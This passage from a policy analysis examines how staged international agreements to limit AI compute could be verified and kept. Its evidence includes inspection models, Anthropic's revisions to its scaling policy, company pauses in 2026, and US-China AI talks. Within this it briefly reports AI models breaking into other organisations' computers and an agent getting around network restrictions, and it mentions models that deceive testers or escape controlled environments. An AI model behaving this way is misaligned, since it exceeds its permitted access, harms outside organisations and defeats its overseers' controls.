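If the next stage depends on verification, a reluctant government can dispute the verification. In the 1963 nuclear test ban negotiations that Daley describes, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. A country might also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions under which this would work best. No measurement could determine how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

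A government that regretted a compute agreement could point to each new way to hide training runs as proof that it was too early for the next stage. Daley recommends that both sides agree in advance on which threats to test for and let independent experts try to reproduce the results. The two sides could ask a neutral team to hide 100 training runs among ordinary work, and agree that it is enough for inspectors to find 90. The team would have to be neutral because a government that wanted a delay could make its own runs unusually hard to find.

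A fixed date makes indefinite delay harder and gives governments a reason to pay for verification research. Without one, the research can drag on. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive test ban. But even with a fixed date, the research may not finish on time. If a training ceiling took effect in 2029 and the means to check it arrived in 2031, a state that complied would have to trust its rival for two years without being able to check. The rival would know this and might cheat, mainly out of fear that the first state was cheating too.

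Drafters could set a deadline for installing meters instead of for the compute ceiling. Both governments would promise to install meters in an agreed number of data centres by a certain date, which inspectors could easily confirm, and the ceiling would take effect once the meters had passed their test. In Gan's model, the monitoring that deters cheating costs more the longer a pause lasts, which is a further reason to hurry.

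### When inspection itself is a threat

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of undetected cheating cannot by itself explain why states seldom limit their weapons, because a state could always let inspectors in. But inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. An agreement has to reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that the other side gains by attacking the state it has inspected.

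Their model has one state that may secretly arm and another that watches it. In each period, arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state still notices it with probability τ. A newly armed state is better off by G than one that the other side has caught and punished. By avoiding a conflict or an arms race, the two states save a total of S, which is the most the watching state can offer for good behaviour. With δ as the weight on the next period, an agreement that relies on spying alone is possible only if

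δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is what the arming state risks losing, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 40 for G, 1 for k, 10 for S and almost no discounting, the temptation is 3, and the chance of detection, τ, must be at least 22%. If spies would notice cheating only 10% of the time, the states need inspectors to raise τ to that level.

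If inspectors raise τ to 50%, the arming state needs about 5.5 of the 10 units to stay honest, which leaves 4.5 for the watching state. But if what the inspectors learn would make an attack or an arms race worth 5 units more to the watching state, that state will break the agreement, other things being equal, even though better inspection has made the arming state easier to keep honest.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Washington Naval Treaty also fits the pattern, since spies could count battleships. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The Iraqi case suggests that a state that refuses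 a compute inspection may fear how the findings would be used, even if it has not broken the agreement.

Daley applies the argument to data centres, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A missile silo is easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data centre is easy to recognise, but it may serve customers, spies and the armed forces at once. An inspector checking a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but control of superintelligence might, even if the balance between openness and security is not ideal.

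Stages ease the problem at first. The parties can begin with satellite images and lists of large sites, which reveal little that a rival's spies don't already know. Each can then see whether the other misuses what it learns, and stop before inspectors reach more sensitive places. By the last stage, however, a state is as exposed as it would have been under a single deadline. A state that leaves also keeps what it has learned, so it could join, map its rival's data centres and then leave. The map would stay accurate longer than a count of chips, because large buildings don't move, and Plan A's monitored sites are meant to be within the rival's reach.

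Drafters can limit what inspectors learn, for example by specifying a power meter outside a building instead of a person inside. States could also keep AI data centres away from military sites. Daley warns that even power readings and reports of idle chips could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store them and analyse them later with better AI. He would therefore let the inspected state check what inspectors had collected and kept, and would test how much the records revealed. Nobody has shown that these safeguards would work against a state.

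### The argument that China would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They consider verification close to impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They also contend that Beijing wants an agreement because it "intends to cheat". They expect courts to make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in AI, so slowing everyone else would help it catch up.

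That last point is a strong objection to a ban on particular uses of AI but a much weaker one to a limit on chips or training, because inspectors would check such a limit by looking at hardware and electricity use.

Smuggling lends some support to the charge. In 2025, Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. The CyberWire quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, accusing China's leading AI companies of "brazenly violating" US export controls. This is imperfect evidence about a treaty, because evading a rival's controls is different from breaking one's own promise. But it shows that chips can go missing between the factory and the data centre, where a count based on supply records is least reliable.

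Supporters of verification reply that it is meant to expose cheating and does not depend on good faith. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheats are well-funded states. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many small data centres will work almost as well as training in one, and that better algorithms will sharply increase what a given amount of compute can do. If American companies do obey the law more reliably, and American journalists and employees expose those that don't, Washington would also learn more from inspections than Beijing would, so the United States would gain more from equal inspection rights.

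Detecting a violation helps only if other governments act on it. Dodge and Hochberg recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and took no action that would stop it. This is their most serious objection, and better monitoring can't resolve it. In a staged agreement, the other side can at least refuse to make its next cut, though that may not matter to a cheater that already has the lead it wanted.

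Dodge and Hochberg instead favour denying China advanced chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools for as long as possible. That policy doesn't depend on Chinese promises, but governments would still have to know where the chips go. With no agreement, they would have to find out without inspectors in China.

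## How AI pledges with exits and with dates have been kept

No compute agreement is in force, so the closest direct evidence on exits and deadlines comes from existing AI pledges. Companies have promised to hold back under certain conditions, the European Union has set deadlines for companies, and the United States and China have begun making promises to each other about AI. None of these parties gave up compute in return for a rival's restraint.

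### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied the company's safety duties to what its models could do rather than to dates, so it worked like a staged agreement with only one party. If a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

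Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an escape clause from the start, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The clause first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic also had to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

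In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that its newest models posed a low biological risk, so it activated its third level of safeguards (ASL-3). It had no proof of danger, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) says that more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic kept its promise when the burden was reasonable, but it also narrowed what it had promised. Also in May 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats in question did not call for such protection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes less charitably that requirements changed somewhat when they became inconvenient.

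The next level would have been much harder to meet, because Anthropic would probably have had to protect its models from state-backed thieves. Its leaders thought they might reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky, who led the policy rewrite, saw no plausible way to build the protections that fast without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it almost as severely. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause.

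| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards are not ready** | Anthropic pauses, unless the escape clause applies | No general duty to pause |
| **If rivals do less** | Anthropic starts from high safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from lower safeguards and may leave them there |
| **Protection against theft by states** | A duty at the next level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
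| **ASL-3 protections** | Required | Still required |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still requires the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must wait until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all competitors with models that capable can make such an argument, Anthropic must wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

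Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors resembles a reciprocal stage, since its restraint depends on theirs. But the policy says the company will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Companies don't inspect each other, so even a sincere promise to match a rival may never take effect.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a reminder that it could still pause in other circumstances. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Any company can pause without a policy, so the new wording gives competitors little to rely on.

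### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore rewrote the policy in advance instead of using its escape clause, which would have required it to press the government for regulation. The rewrite needed only the approval of its board, after consultation with a trust that helps oversee the company. Drafters who attach conditions to an exit need to make sure a party can't avoid them by changing the text.

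Anthropic also found that it could not tell when a duty had begun. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which models pass the quick tests for biological knowledge but longer studies finish only after more powerful models are available. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger level would persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertain results made a weak case. It also blames an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards without government help.

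Williams and Freund also report that a company has a reason not to declare that it has reached a level if doing so would force it to pause. A state would have the same reason under an agreement whose stages depend on AI capabilities, as in Plan A. Such levels leave much room for dispute because they are hard to define. Anthropic revised its definition of one, at which AI dramatically accelerates AI research, in April and again in July, and wrote that the level "has proven difficult to operationalize". Inspectors could more easily certify that a state had sealed 100,000 chips than that its AI had reached such a level.

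Karnofsky goes further and questions the value of rigid commitments. He thinks AI changes too fast for a company to know which promises will still make sense, and that employees who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its letter and not its purpose. In his view, the old policy succeeded as an internal goal by leading many departments to cooperate on filters against requests for help with weapons. He doubts they would otherwise have made the filters as robust. He adds that a voluntary pause was never one of the policy's core aims.

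Many outsiders had understood the policy differently. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another objection in the thread is that if people can change a commitment to pause at any time, they haven't committed to a pause. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but thinks people should judge a revision on its merits.

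Williams and Freund came to view the change fairly positively. They would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they did not consider the original promise credible even before Anthropic withdrew it. They do worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without copying the new risk reports that Anthropic introduced alongside it.

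Anthropic has also set itself dates. Its 2023 policy required it to test its models every three months. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months, partly because teams had been rushing the tests. It also set a goal of finding weaknesses in its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October 2026. The goal was not binding, and Anthropic judged for itself whether it had succeeded. The company also wanted the result for its own sake, so finishing early is poor evidence that it would meet a deadline for giving something up.

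### Pauses in 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its promise, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around network restrictions, OpenAI paused further training and other work on its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

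Eadicicco reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in release is a much weaker restraint than a limit on training, because a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research.

These pauses show that a company may stop without having promised to, at least for a while and after a visible failure. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to continue. A competitor that also wanted to pause could not know how long the other would wait, and could not check that it had stopped. The companies seem to recognise this problem. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's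 chief scientist has also supported coordinating to slow down.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He describes the company's voluntary steps and proposes principles for legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that setting a good example is enough. He argues that because Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, it encourages its competitors both to adopt better safeguards and to race.

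The US government tried a joint promise instead. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with no legal force. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with the agreements that the US committee on foreign investment negotiates with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and use the word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to develop standards. A company would not need an exit, because it could ignore the recommended controls without breaking a promise.

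### Dates in Seoul and Brussels

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. About a dozen of the twenty published one by the Paris summit or soon afterwards, counting a draft from xAI. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the ten days before the summit, so the deadline probably pushed some companies to finish. But it had little effect after it passed. Williams and Freund counted only twelve companies with such frameworks in 2026, so at least eight signatories still had none a year after the deadline. xAI gave itself another three months to complete its draft, missed that deadline too, and finished in August 2025.

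Publishing a document takes a large company little effort, yet about two-fifths of the signatories failed to do it. The only penalty they faced was criticism, which was unlikely to do much harm to a company that few people were watching. The signatories had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic was one of them, and version 3.0 no longer includes that promise without conditions.

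The European Union's AI Act set legally binding dates. Companies that supply AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring were to meet "high-risk" duties from 2 August 2026, and makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, had another year. Violations could bring fines, which for a large company could reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. In late July 2026, days before the first date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect and postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

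The main justification for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The European Commission had proposed starting the duties a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates alone, which give companies more certainty. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce duties that companies can't easily meet or postpone them again.

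The fines gave companies a reason to meet the dates, but legislators could still change the dates. The states that write a compute agreement are also the parties it binds, so a penalty will not hold them to a deadline that they can agree to move whenever it becomes inconvenient for both.

The Act's bans on certain uses of AI took effect on schedule in February 2025, as did its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The postponed duties still have dates, and companies that prepared early have not wasted their work. A postponement by law is public and applies to everyone, unlike a company's quiet failure to publish a framework. But if two states delayed a limit on compute by 16 months, as the EU did with the first set of postponed duties, each could train several more generations of models in the meantime.

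### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China resumed talks on AI safety after a break of about two years. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to establish a dialogue. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina, describes it as a possible path to more substantial breakthroughs. In September, the two leaders agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled the dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

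Trump ruled out anything more restrictive. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead at a year or more. He said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, which fits the view of Plan A's co-author that the side falling behind generally wants a deal more. Trump also said he did not want the two countries to open up to each other while the United States was ahead, which would rule out most of the inspections that a compute agreement needs.

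In November, the two presidents went a little further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times reported. He described no way to check this, and governments could disagree about what counts as major or how much a person must do. Four days before he spoke, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Neither the incident channel nor the military understanding limits how much compute either country may build or use.

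In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think the talks should stay modest, with technical experts meeting regularly to compare ways of testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and AI help with building weapons. Neither side would adopt a safeguard only because the other did. Their example is a 2024 statement in which Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a position each government favoured for its own reasons. They would leave export controls out of the talks and consider limits on the release of models only after the two sides had gradually built trust.

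Their case is partly practical. At a meeting in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also favours letting each country improve safety in parallel, because binding agreements with real penalties are "probably not possible right now". This approach requires little trust because neither government makes a bargain it could break. For the same reason, successful talks would be little evidence of whether either country would accept a burdensome limit in exchange for the other's.

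Others think more is possible. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, the former White House official who accused Chinese companies of evading export controls. He wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on US capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control but suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues for cooperation because the American lead is limited. It argues that Washington can't indefinitely keep China from acquiring more compute, and that each increase in compute improves AI by less than the one before. If so, the United States should bargain while it still has something to offer.

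The course of the talks gives some support to both sides. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the parties should not aim even for shared norms, but by November the presidents had reportedly agreed on one. That norm closely resembles the 2024 nuclear statement, though, and governments may have accepted it because it required little of them. Both countries also see some of the same dangers. In an interview with The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao says a Chinese government framework now lists models that deceive their testers, escape from controlled environments or improve themselves. However, the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to monitor training.

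Zhao also identifies an obstacle that inspections would not remove. Amodei has combined his calls to slow down with proposals to block chip sales to China and preserve the US lead, and Beijing is likely to judge such a package by its effect on competition as well as on safety. Zhao considers incident notification, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups the most practical places to start. These topics suit the early stages of the MIRI sequence, but the two governments could cooperate on all of them for years without reaching the sequence's limits on compute.

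### Why states might behave differently

Neither exits nor dates held reliably when changing them had few consequences. Anthropic had tied its demanding obligations to capabilities and the EU had tied its own to dates, but both revised them before they took effect. This comparison does not show which design would work better in a verified agreement between states. Most of these promises had neither a serious penalty nor a partner who would respond, and a date without a penalty leaves the incentives in the six-step example unchanged.

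The most important difference between Anthropic's promise to pause and a staged agreement between states may be that Anthropic had no partner. No competitor had stopped work in return, so none resumed it when Anthropic dropped the promise. A state that cheated early in a staged agreement would lose its rival's later cuts if the rival noticed, which gives it a reason to comply that Anthropic never had. A state also can't rewrite a treaty alone, though it may be able to leave, as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal.

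A compute agreement could also remove the reason Anthropic gave for its change, which was that it couldn't accept certain limits alone. The company's critics replied that it should do more to secure rules for everyone. An agreement would bind the main rivals, and inspectors could tell each whether the other was complying. It would not settle what to do about a state outside the agreement. Anthropic's history suggests that a signatory may want to loosen its obligations when it expects an outsider to catch up, even before one does. Finke's short notice period is meant for that situation.

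In other ways, states would be harder to hold to their commitments than companies. A European company that misses a legal deadline faces a regulator and a court, but no court can compel the United States or China to shut down a data centre. Public criticism may matter less to a government that believes its security is at stake. A company that fears careless competitors can ask its government to regulate them all, the remedy Anthropic now recommends. Rival states have no higher authority to ask, so they would have to build enforcement into the agreement.
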